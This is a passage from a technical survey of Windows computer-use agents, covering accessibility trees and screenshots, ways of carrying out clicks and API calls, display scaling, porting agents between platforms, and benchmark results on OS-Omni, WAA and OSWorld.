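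LUMOS is a reasonable design, but the evidence for it does not include a success rate, only two small case studies and a set of software tests. In the case studies, the agent writes text in Notepad and passes a search for Outlook to Windows Search. The software tests check things such as whether the harness replaces old text correctly. Thota proposes comparing LUMOS's text records with screenshots and text recognition on identical tasks, and measuring success, time and the amount of model input. That is the right experiment, but Thota reports no results from it, and says that LUMOS has not been demonstrated on mail clients, video editors and other complex programs.

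### The case for screenshots alone

Much recent work instead drops the tree entirely. In *OS-Omni*, a benchmark published in November, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) give agents only screenshots in all their reported experiments. They do this because every platform can supply a screenshot, whereas accessibility trees differ between systems and programs and may be incomplete or missing. The same method then works on every platform, and the developer doesn't have to tune an overlap rule, run a second detector, or decide when the tree has become unreliable.

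Part of this argument is about benchmarks. OS-Omni covers Windows, Linux, macOS, two phone systems and the web, so it needs an input that is the same everywhere. A company that automates one Windows accounting program doesn't need this, and if the program has a good accessibility tree, ignoring it seems wasteful.

The stronger argument is that screenshots alone now work rather well. This table gives results on OS-Omni's 48 Windows tasks.

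| Who attempted the tasks | Success on Windows |
|---|---|
| People | 78.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.3% |

The human participants had basic software skills and hadn't seen the tasks before. GPT-6 Astra completed about six fewer tasks than they did. These scores show that an agent can perform well in Windows without reading the accessibility tree, but they can't be compared with UFO²'s because the tasks and models differ.

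The published OS-Omni results cover only screenshots, so they don't show that the accessibility tree is useless. Shen and colleagues list visual grounding errors among the most frequent failures, including clicks on a control next to the right one. A tree with accurate rectangles should prevent some of these errors. It would help less when an agent loses track of copied information or forgets a required file, which they also found often. OS-Omni also supports runs with the tree alone and with the tree and screenshots together, so these inputs could be compared.

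The strongest models may gain little from the accessibility tree. In Wang and colleagues' Linux tests, GPT-5.4 lost less than three percentage points without it. The weaker models in OS-Omni may gain more than the leading ones, although a model that completes 6% of the tasks surely has other problems besides finding controls.

For the leading models, the accessibility tree may be more useful for checking clicks than for listing controls to choose from. Suppose a model working from a screenshot names "Archive" as its target but gives a point on "Delete". With a query like the one in LUMOS, the harness could look up the control at that point through UIA, compare it with the one the model named, and stop before clicking. This requires neither a full tree nor a numbered screenshot. On a canvas, UIA would return only the canvas, so the harness would have to allow the click without checking it.

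## Carrying out the chosen action

Once the model has chosen a control, the harness has to operate it. Suppose the "Save As" window is open in Word and the model has picked the Save button. The harness can move the mouse to the button and click, call the button's Invoke function through UIA, or ignore the window and have Word save the document through a native API call. All three should produce the same file, but they fail in different ways.

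| Method | What it needs | What can go wrong | How the agent can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated click or keystroke | The control's position, and the right window in front | The window moves or loses focus, or Windows blocks the input | Take a new screenshot, or read the control's new value from the tree |
| UIA pattern call | A provider that supports the pattern | The call reports success but nothing changes | Read the control's state again and look for new windows |
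| Native API call | A programming interface, and a function that uses it | The function acts on the wrong document or skips a warning | Read the data back or open the saved file |

Microsoft's *You can't simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited* (2025) advises developers to try UIA first and to simulate input where a program's UIA support is insufficient. It mentions a program's own object model, such as Word's, as a less typical option. UFO² instead prefers native API calls where it has them.

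### Clicks and keystrokes

To simulate input, a program calls the Windows function SendInput, which inserts mouse and keyboard events into the same stream as real ones. This works on almost anything a person could click, including a canvas. Posting a "key pressed" message directly to the target program is simpler but can fail. Microsoft describes a customer who tried this on a program that also monitored the keyboard through a separate channel. The posted messages never reached that channel, so the program's two records of keyboard input disagreed and it misbehaved.

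A click at a set position may miss its target if the screen has changed since the screenshot. If the model takes ten seconds to answer, for example, a notification could cover the button in that time. To catch such changes, Wang and colleagues' harness compares the open windows, their order and their layout with those in the last screenshot just before a click. If anything differs, it sends no input and gives the model a new screenshot. The check doesn't cover the contents of windows, so it would miss a late-loading banner that pushed down every button on a web page.

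Windows can also block the input. According to Microsoft, a program can send simulated input only to programs with the same or lower privileges. An agent running as an ordinary user therefore can't click in a window that runs with administrator rights. Neither SendInput's return value nor its error code identifies this as the cause, so the agent may keep repeating a click that can't work until the permissions change.

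### Pattern calls

A pattern call doesn't depend on the control's position, and it often works while the window is in the background. *UI Automation* describes a Microsoft command-line tool that lets AI agents and developers operate Windows programs. Most of its commands use UIA patterns, and it simulates a mouse click only for controls that don't support Invoke.

Some failures are easy to spot because they raise specific errors. The example code in Microsoft's *InvokePattern.Invoke Method* handles one error for a disabled control and another for a control that doesn't support InvokePattern. But Invoke is supposed to return immediately, often before the program has finished the action, so a success code confirms only that the request went through.

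Cua's *Modality Test Suite & Harnesses* shows that whether an action works depends heavily on the toolkit used to build the program. Cua makes an open-source driver for operating desktop programs, and tests it on small applications that display their own state, such as a slider's value, so that what the driver attempted can be compared with what changed. In a Windows program built with WebView2, which displays web content, the driver could set a text field's value, but scrolling did nothing. In WinUI 3, a newer Microsoft toolkit, ordinary clicks worked, but right-clicks and drags returned an error. The clearest silent failure was in a web view on a Mac, where the driver set a text field's value but the page never received the event that normally follows typing, so the rest of the page didn't update. The same problem could leave a Submit button disabled on a form that enables it only after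 typing.

Choosing the wrong pattern can also have an unwanted effect. Microsoft's *Invoke Control Pattern* gives the example of Excel's Fill Color control, which supports both Invoke and ExpandCollapse. ExpandCollapse opens the colour menu, but Invoke immediately fills the selected cells with the current colour. An agent that uses Invoke to open the menu therefore changes the sheet instead.

Invoking a button that opens a dialog can also deadlock an agent. If the application doesn't return from Invoke before it shows the dialog, the calling program stays blocked until the dialog closes, according to Microsoft's *IInvokeProvider::Invoke method (uiautomationcore.h)*. The agent then can't press a button in the dialog to close it, because it is still waiting for the first call to finish. A harness can avoid this by making the call on a separate thread.

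### Checking the effect

Zhang, Xue and colleagues found in *Don't Act Blindly* that agents often generate their next action without checking that the last one succeeded. Delays and interruptions then cause failures that the agent doesn't notice and lead it to repeat actions without effect.

Cua's driver reports whether it could confirm the effect of each action. According to Cua, the driver first tries a pattern call in the background, the only method whose effect it can verify itself. If that fails, the agent can click at a position in the background and, as a last resort, bring the window to the front and use ordinary input. Browser pages have a separate set of tools.

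Wang and colleagues' harness also distinguishes input that was definitely never sent from input that may have had an effect. For example, an agent trying to send an email can safely click Send again if the first click never reached the program. If the click might have reached it, the agent should check the Sent folder first, because a second click could send the email twice.

An agent sometimes needs a different source of information to check whether an action worked. In one run in the image editor GIMP, the agent typed "Square" into a field, but the accessibility tree didn't show the new value. A screenshot confirmed that the text was there, and the agent then pressed OK through the tree.

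### How UFO² chooses between functions and the interface

In UFO², a component called Puppeteer carries out the actions. A developer registers a function with its name, its arguments and the application it belongs to, and UFO² adds it to the actions available to that application's AppAgent. According to Zhang and colleagues, Puppeteer calls a function rather than performing the equivalent interface steps. If the call fails or no suitable function exists, UFO² uses clicks and keystrokes instead.

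The model makes much of the decision between calling a function and using the interface. Microsoft's *Hybrid GUI–API Action Layer* describes an AppAgent that has both kinds of tools available and picks the one that fits the task. Microsoft suggests functions for bulk data and precise calculations, and the interface for custom dialogs or checking a layout. In its examples, filling 1,000 Excel cells takes about two seconds with a function and 300 seconds with clicks. These timings are illustrative, but functions are surely faster for this kind of task.

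Falling back to the interface can repeat an action that has already taken effect. For example, if a function inserts a table and then reports an error, redoing the job through the interface adds a second table. The agent should check the document before it tries another method.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods on an OSWorld-W task in which the agent exports an Excel sheet as a CSV file, a plain text format for tables. The agent took five steps to open the save window, choose the format and confirm through the interface, but only one step when it called a function named save_as. Both attempts succeeded, but the single call left fewer chances for a wrong click. A CSV file holds only one sheet, so in a workbook with several sheets the agent would still have to check that it had exported the right one.

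### The test with Office functions

Zhang and colleagues then tested the functions on OSWorld-W, where 27 of the 49 tasks are Office tasks. They report writing 12 functions by hand, but their published list has ten. In Word, the functions select text or a paragraph, set the font, and save the document. In Excel, they insert a table, select a range, reorder columns, and save. The PowerPoint functions set a slide's background colour and save the presentation.

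| Model | Available actions | Tasks completed | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Interface only | 8 of 49 | 16.3% | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | Interface and functions | 11 of 49 | 22.4% | 12.9 |
| o1 | Interface only | 8 of 49 | 16.3% | 16.0 |
| o1 | Interface and functions | 12 of 49 | 24.5% | 6.6 |

The step counts cover only the tasks that a model completed both ways, at most eight per model. A gain of three or four tasks is small enough that chance could explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues developed the functions while focusing on these 27 tasks, so the results probably overstate how much the same number of functions would help an ordinary user.

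The two models benefited differently. GPT-4o recovered a quarter of the tasks that had failed because it couldn't detect a control, which is consistent with two out of eight. An agent that can call a function to set a font doesn't need to find the font menu. o1 gained most on tasks that had failed because of bad planning, with a recovery rate consistent with three out of 17. It also used far fewer steps, while GPT-4o saved less than one per task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to o1 being more ready to use a function instead of a series of clicks.

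The main limitation is that developers have to write the functions, which they can do only if the program offers an interface for them. Microsoft's *Wrapping Application Native APIs as MCP Action Servers* tells developers to learn the application's programming interface and then write a Python file that makes its functions available to the agent. Even for Word, a popular program with an extensive interface, Microsoft's *WordCOMExecutor Server* lists just six functions, which insert a table; select text, a table or a paragraph; set a font; and save the document. UFO² would still have to use the menus to add a footnote.

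*UltraCUA* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes extracting such tools automatically from software documentation. This could save developers much of the work of writing them, though someone would still have to test that each tool works as described.

### Several actions from one model call

Most of an agent's time goes on waiting for the model, so UFO² can also ask for several actions at once. Zhang and colleagues call this speculative multi-action execution, because the harness doesn't know in advance whether the later actions will still be possible. Their algorithm works like this:

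1. The harness sends the model the current state of the window and asks for *k* actions. Each one names a control and an operation, with a reason.
2. The harness starts an empty list of completed actions.
3. It takes the next planned action and asks UIA whether the control is enabled and visible.
4. If the control fails either test, the harness stops.
5. Otherwise, it performs the action, adds it to the list, and reads the window's state again.
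6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has used up the plan.
7. If it completed fewer than *k* actions, it reports which ones it did and asks the model for a new plan.

In one example, the model plans to click Paste, then Quick Style, then Grid Filled. The harness checks that Paste is enabled and visible, clicks it, and then does the same for Quick Style. But Grid Filled is now missing, probably because clicking Quick Style changed the layout. The harness stops and reports two completed actions, and the model plans again from the new screen. The agent has used two model calls where it would otherwise have needed at least three.

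The table compares single actions with this method. The step counts again cover only tasks completed both ways.

| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Average steps | Tasks behind the step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAA | GPT-4o | 23.4% → 23.4% | 10.0 → 8.8 | 30 |
| WAA | o1 | 25.3% → 24.7% | 10.0 → 8.9 | 32 |
| OSWorld-W | GPT-4o | 22.4% → 24.5% | 13.3 → 7.4 | 10 |
| OSWorld-W | o1 | 24.5% → 26.5% | 6.8 → 3.3 | 10 |

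The number of tasks completed never changed by more than one, so the method seems to save steps without much harm. Zhang and colleagues advertise 51% fewer model calls in their project overview, but that figure is the best of the four results and comes from ten tasks. On WAA, the saving was 11% to 12%.

The checks establish only that an action is possible, not that it is still the right one. If the clipboard held the wrong table, Paste and Quick Style would still pass. Zhang and colleagues' other example has the same weakness. UFO² centres a heading in Word by selecting its text and then clicking Center, both from one model call. If the selection fails, the Center button remains enabled and visible, so the harness clicks it and Word centres whichever paragraph contains the cursor.

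Wang and colleagues' 2026 interface makes more checks. It rejects an action if the control has been replaced, and it also lets the model add a waiting step, such as continuing only once a box it ticked shows as ticked. The tool for selecting text reports what it selected, and the model is instructed to check this report before applying a command. That would catch the mistake with the heading, though reading the report takes another model call.

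Claude Opus 5.5 batched two or more actions in 58% of the calls in which it operated the desktop, compared with 11% to 21% for the three other models tested.

### How long a step takes

Zhang and colleagues divide each UFO² step into taking a screenshot, detecting controls, preparing the prompt, running the model and carrying out the action. Running the model took about ten seconds, which was most of the step's time. They say a whole task takes roughly a minute, which fits the six or so steps the full system needed with o1 but not the ten or so it needed with GPT-4o.

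The project overview gives a more optimistic example, which assumes three seconds per model call. Filling ten fields takes 30 seconds with one call per field and eight seconds with a single call for all of them. At the ten seconds per call measured in the paper, one call per field would take about 100 seconds, so batching would save more time than the example suggests.

Steps haven't become much faster since then. On WAA in 2026, each step took about 13 seconds with Wang and colleagues' interface and 14 with Cua's driver. Average time per task fell more, from 344 seconds with Cua's driver to 220 with Wang and colleagues' interface, mostly because GPT-5.4 needed 17 steps per task instead of 24.

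### Agents that mix code with clicks

Many agents now write code as well as operate controls, and sometimes the code itself operates the controls. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) describes an interface in which the model writes a Python program that issues clicks and keystrokes through the PyAutoGUI library. The program can include loops and perform many actions, but the model still has to know where to click. The harness checks the program's syntax before running it but doesn't check the screen between clicks, so the program can keep clicking after an unexpected window has opened.

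Other agents can bypass the interface by running code. *OS-Helix* (2026) describes training one model both to click and to run Python or shell commands that change files directly. In *HybridCUA* (2026), the model acts through a single command tool, which runs either an ordinary shell command or a short program of clicks. After each action, the model gets a screenshot and any text the command printed.

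*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its main agent has no mouse or keyboard and works on files and application data through a shell, Python and a file editor. If it can't reach the data for part of a job this way, or if that part is inherently visual, such as dragging a selection on a canvas, it passes the part to a separate agent that uses the screen.

They argue that a screenshot shows only part of what a task involves. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may hold a typed number or a formula, and the two look the same on the sheet. A few lines of Python can read the formula exactly.

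Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 26.9% of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 with StateAct, compared with 20.6% from screenshots. The cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. A separate checker also inspects the saved result without seeing the main agent's account of its work. In one run, it found that only eight of 14 events were in the calendar. But it approved 68 of the 76 flawed results it inspected, mostly because it could check whether a file existed in the right place but not whether its values were correct.

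Unlike clicking, editing a file directly can lose the agent's changes if the file is open in an application. Wang and colleagues warn that the application keeps its own copy of the document and overwrites the file with that copy at the next save. They therefore instruct the model to change an open document within its application, or to save and close it before editing the file.

### Do these agents still test GUI skill?

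StateAct used its screen agent on only 28 of the 108 tasks, so its score measures reasoning and scripting more than finding and clicking controls. But GUI skill still mattered. When Yang and colleagues replaced the screen agent's model with a much smaller one, SFR-CUA, and kept Claude Opus 4.8 as the main agent, the score, with partial credit, fell from 61.6% to 43.2%. This drop is equivalent to losing full credit on about 20 tasks, which is surprisingly large given that the screen agent worked on 28.

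On shorter tasks, the same change made little difference. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original OSWorld, SFR-CUA scored 66.9% and Claude 80.9% when each worked alone. Inside StateAct, they scored 81.1% and 81.9%. Code made up for nearly all of the smaller model's weakness, so a high score there is poor evidence of GUI skill.

Yang and colleagues also report that the replacement did not lower the score on WAA, where StateAct scored 51.2% with SFR-CUA and 50.6% with Claude. This result is less informative because the two models scored almost the same without StateAct, at 40.9% and 41.6%. StateAct's gain of 9 to 10 points is more interesting because it came from changing the harness, not from better clicking.

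WAA's checks allow such shortcuts because they inspect only the end state. In the VLC task, for example, an agent with a shell could write the recording folder into the configuration file without opening the preferences window. That would be fine for a user who just wants the setting changed, but it doesn't test whether the agent can find a control.

An agent's instructions can also affect how much it clicks. Wang and colleagues revised their interface and told GPT-5.4 to send all desktop input through their tools for the screen and the accessibility tree. On 360 Linux tasks, its shell commands fell from 15.1 to 8.5 per task, and its calls to those tools rose from 9.8 to 13.1. Its score rose from 65.8% to 70.1%, although other parts of the interface had changed too.

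For their comparison on Apple computers, Wang and colleagues left out tasks that an agent could finish with scripts. They kept 28 that required the graphical interface, in programs such as Clock and System Settings. GPT-5.4 completed 25 of them with the researchers' interface and 24 with Cua's driver. Even on these tasks, 29% of its tool calls with the researchers' interface were shell commands.

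## Moving an agent to Windows from another platform

Many GUI agents started out on websites, phones or Linux. Moving one to Windows can mean changing the code that observes the screen, the code that carries out actions, the conventions the model learned in training, and the test that measures success. Even a simple task like saving draft.txt from Notepad involves all four. A Linux agent needs new code to read the controls in the "Save as" window, and its clicks have to land in the right place on a Windows display. Its model has to enter a Windows path instead of one that starts with /home, and the checking script has to look for the file in the Windows Documents folder.

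### What each system reports about its controls

UIA exists only on Windows, and other platforms describe their controls differently. *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the differences in detail, because the team collected training data for a family of models on all the major platforms. The table lists the source they used on each platform and a problem they met there.

| Platform | Source of the element list | A problem with it |
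|---|---|---|
| Windows | UIA, plus a separate interface for Java programs | Covered elements look available |
| Ubuntu (Linux) | AT-SPI, the Linux accessibility interface | Positions can be wrong just after a program starts |
| macOS | Apple's Accessibility API | The right-hand pane of System Settings is missing |
| Android | An XML description of the layout | Some items that respond to taps aren't marked as clickable |
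| iOS and iPadOS | None, because Apple restricts access | A parser has to find everything in the screenshot |
| Web | The page's document object model (DOM) | Some developers label plain images as buttons |

Web agents lose the most when they move to Windows because they have relied on the DOM, the browser's structured record of a page. A harness can run code in the page to get each element's exact position, its place in the hierarchy, and text from more than a dozen attributes. Notepad has no DOM, and neither do the browser's own menus and dialogs. Web agents may never have seen those menus, because the screenshot functions in common web automation tools leave them out. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers run web tasks on an ordinary desktop, with the whole browser visible.

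A phone agent usually works with one app filling the screen. A dialog or side drawer can cover buttons that are still in the layout file, but a Windows desktop may have a dozen overlapping windows from different programs.

Linux agents are, in principle, the easiest to move to Windows. *OSWorld* (2024), the benchmark from which WAA took most of its tasks, uses one library to read the accessibility tree on Ubuntu and another on Windows. It then converts the tree to XML, so the rest of the harness can work with a similar format on either system.

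Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents*, propose extending this idea to macOS, Android and the web. Their server would have one adapter per platform to translate every tree into a shared vocabulary of roles and states, so an agent's developer would write the reading code only once. They have no working prototype, and they acknowledge that the server would still have the underlying systems' slow queries and unlabelled buttons.

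### Java programs and covered controls

Windows has more than one accessibility interface. When Liu and colleagues tried to read PyCharm, a programming tool that runs on Java, the standard Windows interface returned an incomplete tree. They had similar trouble with Android Studio, another Java program. They had to switch to the Java Access Bridge, a separate interface for Java programs, which returned PyCharm's complete tree.

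An agent that reads only UIA could therefore do well in Word but find almost no controls in PyCharm. Its harness has to either recognise Java programs and switch from UIA to another interface, or find the controls in screenshots. UFO² would have to use screenshots, since OmniParser is its only listed alternative to UIA.

The Windows tree also doesn't record layer order (which of two overlapping elements is in front). If a drop-down list covers a button, both appear in the tree with valid rectangles, and an agent that tries to click the button will click the list instead. The same problem gave Liu and colleagues false training examples, with labels for buttons that weren't visible in the screenshots.

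They removed many of these by checking the pixels inside each rectangle and treating the element as covered if the rectangle contained a region of solid colour. This rough test would fail to remove a button hidden behind a page of text, and it could discard an empty text field, which is a solid white rectangle even when nothing covers it. That may be acceptable when collecting millions of examples, but a working agent needs to find empty text fields.

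A better check is to find which element is on top at a given point. Liu and colleagues do this on web pages by querying the browser at the centre of each element. UIA has a similar query, which LUMOS uses to check a target.

Ubuntu has the same problem with covered elements, and Liu and colleagues used language models to filter them out. In some Ubuntu applications, the position of every element in the tree was also offset just after launch, and a few random clicks in the window corrected this.

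### How display scaling moves a click

Windows lets a user enlarge text and controls without changing the number of pixels on the screen. This creates two sets of coordinates. Microsoft's *UI Automation and Screen Scaling* gives the example of a button that a developer places at (100, 48). At 125% scaling, its physical position, counted in real pixels, is (125, 60). Its logical position, which the program works with, is still (100, 48). With a scaling factor *s*, the relation is

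physical position = *s* × logical position

UIA reports positions in physical coordinates. Microsoft explains that Windows automatically scales any program that doesn't handle scaling itself, and Microsoft's *PhysicalToLogicalPoint function (winuser.h)* adds that such a program continues to work in logical coordinates. If a harness is one of these programs, it gets physical positions from UIA or a screenshot, but Windows treats the positions it sends to the mouse as logical ones.

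Suppose a screen is 3840 pixels wide, with scaling at 150%, and the model sees a screenshot 1280 pixels wide. A click goes wrong like this:

1. The model finds the Save button at (500, 300) in the small screenshot.
2. The harness multiplies by three and gets (1500, 900), which is the correct physical position.
3. The harness passes (1500, 900) to a mouse function that expects logical coordinates.
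4. Windows multiplies by 1.5, and the click lands at (2250, 1350).

The click is 750 pixels too far right and 450 too low. To hit the button, the harness should have divided the coordinates by 1.5 and sent (1000, 600).

This fault can look random because the error grows with distance from the top-left corner. If the target is at (60, 40), the agent clicks at (90, 60), which may still hit a large button. A developer who tests the agent on a menu near that corner may not notice the fault.

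The usual remedy is to declare the harness "DPI-aware", which tells Windows that the harness will handle scaling itself. Microsoft's *High DPI Reference* lists functions for declaring DPI awareness and for converting points between the two coordinate systems.

UIA coordinates can be wrong when a window moves between monitors with different scaling. *MS Teams*, a report on Microsoft's forum, describes starting Teams on a monitor at 100% scaling and moving it to another at 125%. UIA placed the left edge of the search box at 2935 and its top at 280, but the mouse pointer, held over the box, was at (2454, 10). An agent that clicked using the UIA tree's coordinates would have missed by hundreds of pixels. This is one user's report about one program, but it shows why a harness should compare the tree with a screenshot after a window changes monitors.

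Agents built for the Mac include scaling code that may not suit Windows. Liu and colleagues multiply positions in the Mac's accessibility tree by the screen's scale factor to get pixels. *Tactile* instead converts all positions to Apple's screen points, because agents otherwise confuse screenshot pixels, high-resolution pixels and screen positions. A benchmark that always uses the same virtual screen may never expose an error in either conversion.

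### Keyboard focus and permission prompts

Text normally goes to the app on the screen on a phone, but on Windows several programs can be visible at once and text goes to the one with the keyboard focus. An agent therefore has to check which program has it before typing. WAA gives its agents a command for switching to a named window. Windows also limits which programs can bring a window to the front, so if a harness running in the background tries, Windows may only flash the window's taskbar button.

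An agent running without administrator rights can't click in the windows of programs that have them, and it usually can't approve a request for those rights either. When a program requests them, Windows shows a User Account Control prompt, by default on a separate secure desktop where ordinary programs can't click. On Linux, an agent that has the password can often type it into a terminal.

Better grounding doesn't help here, and an agent shouldn't be able to approve its own request for more privileges. The developer can install the necessary software beforehand, or the agent can stop and wait for the user, as UFO does when it returns PENDING.

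### Habits the model learned elsewhere

A model that clicks by coordinates can work from a Windows screenshot without new code for reading controls. But it may act as if Windows behaved like the systems in its training data. In the public recordings that Liu and colleagues used to train their models to plan, about 260,000 of 322,000 steps (81%) came from phones and only about 28,000 (9%) from desktop computers.

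Some of what a model learns on a phone is useful on Windows. Liu and colleagues gave their models one set of actions covering all platforms. Clicking, typing, waiting, answering and ending a task work everywhere, but right-clicks, drags and keyboard shortcuts are only for desktops and the web, and long presses and a command to return to the home screen are only for phones. So phone recordings can teach a model to open a settings page, but not to right-click a file.

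Controls that look the same can respond differently across platforms. On a standard Android phone, a user can tap either the Wi-Fi label or the switch beside it, but on an iPhone only the switch responds. Liu and colleagues gave the icon priority in such pairs, which is safer on both systems. They also shrank the target rectangles to fit the visible content, because the centre of a wide row is often blank and a model trained to click there learns to click on empty space.

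Data collection can also leave gaps. To explore Windows programs automatically, Liu and colleagues used software that clicked on controls more or less at random. The software skipped controls with words such as "close" or "save" in their names, because clicking them could interrupt the run. As a result, the automatic recordings contain few examples of saving a file. Human experts recorded about 4,000 more task runs across the platforms, which may fill some of that gap.

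Mistakes carry over between platforms too. On Windows, one of the resulting models created an archive without first selecting the files to put in it. On Ubuntu, it tried to restore a file from the trash without selecting the file. Both times, it issued the command but skipped the selection that the command depended on, an error that a better Windows adapter wouldn't correct.

### Turning Linux tasks into Windows tasks

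When researchers move a test to another system, they have to change the tasks as well as the machine. Bonatti and colleagues kept the structure of OSWorld's task files, but their changes to the Linux tasks included:

- replacing Linux file paths with Windows ones
- rewriting terminal commands and scripts for PowerShell, the Windows command shell
- adding a reverse proxy, a program that relays messages, so that the test software could communicate with Edge and Chrome inside the virtual machine
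- correcting the starting conditions and the scripts that check results
- revising the instructions.

A mistake in any of these can look like a failure by the agent. For example, VLC keeps its settings in different folders on Linux and Windows. If a checking script still looked in the Linux folder, an agent that correctly changed VLC's recording folder would score zero.

Bonatti and colleagues wrote the remaining third of the tasks from scratch to cover programs and activities specific to Windows. An agent tuned on OSWorld therefore has an advantage on only part of WAA.

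Licensing prevents Bonatti and colleagues from distributing a ready-made Windows 11 image, so each user downloads a trial copy from Microsoft and runs scripts that prepare it for the test. Two laboratories may therefore end up with slightly different versions of Windows, which may account for some of the difference between their scores.

### A harness tuned on Linux and tested on Windows

The best evidence that an agent can survive the move comes from Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-HARVEST*. They started with Agent S3, an open-source harness in which one model describes the target in words and a smaller one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, finds its coordinates. They then had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the harness's code without changing the models inside it. One round works like this:

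1. The agent attempts each of 80 OSWorld tasks three times.
2. Claude examines the failed runs, using screenshots from before and after each action, and compares them with successful runs of the same task where there are any.
3. It groups failures that recur in different tasks.
4. It edits the harness and predicts how the agent's behaviour will change.
5. The agent repeats the 80 tasks and attempts 80 others. The edit stays if neither score falls, at least one rises, and the predictions mostly hold.

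The version for GPT-5 learned to send repetitive work to code, to save and reload office documents properly, and to check whether a task was possible before giving up. The agent repeated actions uselessly in 10 of the 80 tuning tasks, down from 22, and misjudged whether the task was possible in 2, down from 9.

Yang and colleagues then froze the harness and ran it on WAA with a limit of 50 steps. With GPT-5, the score rose from 50.88% with the original Agent S3 to 64.75%, a gain equivalent to about 21 tasks. With the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B, it rose from 38.21% to 44.68%, a gain equivalent to about ten tasks.

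This is a large gain for a harness that its developers never tuned on Windows. The gain makes sense because an agent that repeats a useless click or forgets to save wastes effort on any system.

The move to Windows seems to have involved some Windows-specific work, and some of the test tasks may have resembled tasks used in tuning. Yang and colleagues write that they changed only the platform adapters, but their detailed description also includes new prompt wording and shell commands for Windows. Many WAA tasks are versions of OSWorld tasks, and the tuning process used 160 of OSWorld's 361 tasks, either to find faults or to decide which edits to keep. If WAA's adapted tasks are spread evenly over OSWorld, about 45 of them have a Linux original among those 160.

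Familiar tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gain, though. With a 15-step limit, GPT-5's score rose by 5.5 points on 201 OSWorld tasks not used in the tuning.

The test also included OpenCUA models, though only on Linux. These models learned to output mouse and keyboard commands in a particular format. Tuning their harnesses raised their OSWorld scores by 3.5 to 4.7 points, compared with 6.9 to 12.3 for the general models. Yang and colleagues suggest that OpenCUA adapts less easily to new tools, which would also matter when moving such a model to Windows.

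### The same agents on both systems

Yang and colleagues also collected published results for other agents, including OS-Symphony and VLAA-GUI, two more harnesses that work with various models. With these results, we can compare the same combinations of harness and model on OSWorld-Verified and WAA. All scores in the table are percentages, with agents limited to 50 steps.

| Harness and model | OSWorld, all tasks | WAA, all tasks | OSWorld, office | WAA, office |
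|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-HARVEST, GPT-5 | 65.9 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 44.2 |
| GUI-HARVEST, Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.5 | 44.7 | 46.2 | 20.9 |
| OS-Symphony, GPT-5 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 54.8 |
| OS-Symphony, GPT-5-Mini | 58.1 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 42.9 |
| OS-Symphony, Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.9 | 45.3 | 40.9 | 26.2 |
| VLAA-GUI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.1 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 32.6 |

Windows seems to make a difference, even though the overall scores are close. Both benchmarks use LibreOffice for office tasks, yet every combination scored between 10 and 37 points lower on WAA. WAA's overall scores stay high because the agents did well in other areas, such as Windows settings.

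Windows may be only part of the reason for the drop. WAA's office tasks cover documents and spreadsheets, while OSWorld's also include presentations. OSWorld-Verified uses corrected checking scripts, and WAA may still contain faulty ones. The agents may also rely on shortcuts that work less well on Windows, such as scripts that edit LibreOffice files. A fair comparison would test one agent on the hundred or so shared tasks on both systems, with equally reliable checking scripts.

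### Would UFO²'s design work on Linux or a Mac?

Zhang and colleagues discuss moving UFO² in the opposite direction, from Windows to Linux and macOS. They argue that its modular design makes this straightforward because both platforms have counterparts to UIA. They left cross-platform versions to future work, so they did not test this claim in the paper.

The argument is convincing for the parts that don't depend on Windows, such as splitting a request between a HostAgent and several AppAgents and sharing results on a blackboard. Developers would need new code to read the controls, and the new accessibility trees would have their own faults, such as the missing pane in the Mac's System Settings. The Office functions depend on COM, so developers would have to rewrite them for the interface each application offers on the new platform. The second desktop depends on Windows Remote Desktop and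 would need a replacement.

GUI-HARVEST moved a harness that finds controls in screenshots, and the improvements that still helped after the move concern when to retry, save or stop. UFO² depends much more on the accessibility tree and on direct calls to applications, which are the parts that differ most between systems. GUI-HARVEST therefore doesn't establish whether an agent like UFO² could be moved between systems.

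*UFO3* (2025), a later paper from the same project, instead uses a single Linux agent that works through system tools. Its results on Linux machines therefore don't show whether a HostAgent and its AppAgents could operate LibreOffice there.

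## How many Windows tasks agents complete

UFO completed 86% of the requests in its first test in 2024, but only 19.5% of the tasks on Windows Agent Arena (WAA) in results from a year later. The two tests used different tasks and underlying models, and allowed the agent a different number of attempts. Differences like these make many published scores hard to compare.

### What counts as success

Most tests on Windows measure *final success*, which is whether the end result passes the task's check. Shen and colleagues write this as R(τ) = g(s_T), where τ is the whole run, s_T is the machine's final state, and g is the task's checking script. An agent that gets 19 of 20 spreadsheet cells right therefore usually scores zero.

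In UFO's first test, Zhang and colleagues also measured *correct steps*, the share of the agent's actions that were right. This gives some idea of how far a failed run got, but it weights all mistakes equally, so an agent that makes nine correct clicks and then sends an email to the wrong person scores 90%.

*Partial progress* gives credit for finished parts of the result. *UI-Mate* (2026), which presents an open model for operating computers and a new test of office work, defines it as

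partial score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here cᵢ is the score for checkpoint *i*, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a task is to book a meeting (weight 2) and message two colleagues (weight 1 each). An agent that books the meeting and messages only one colleague gets 3/4, or 75%, but its final success is still zero.

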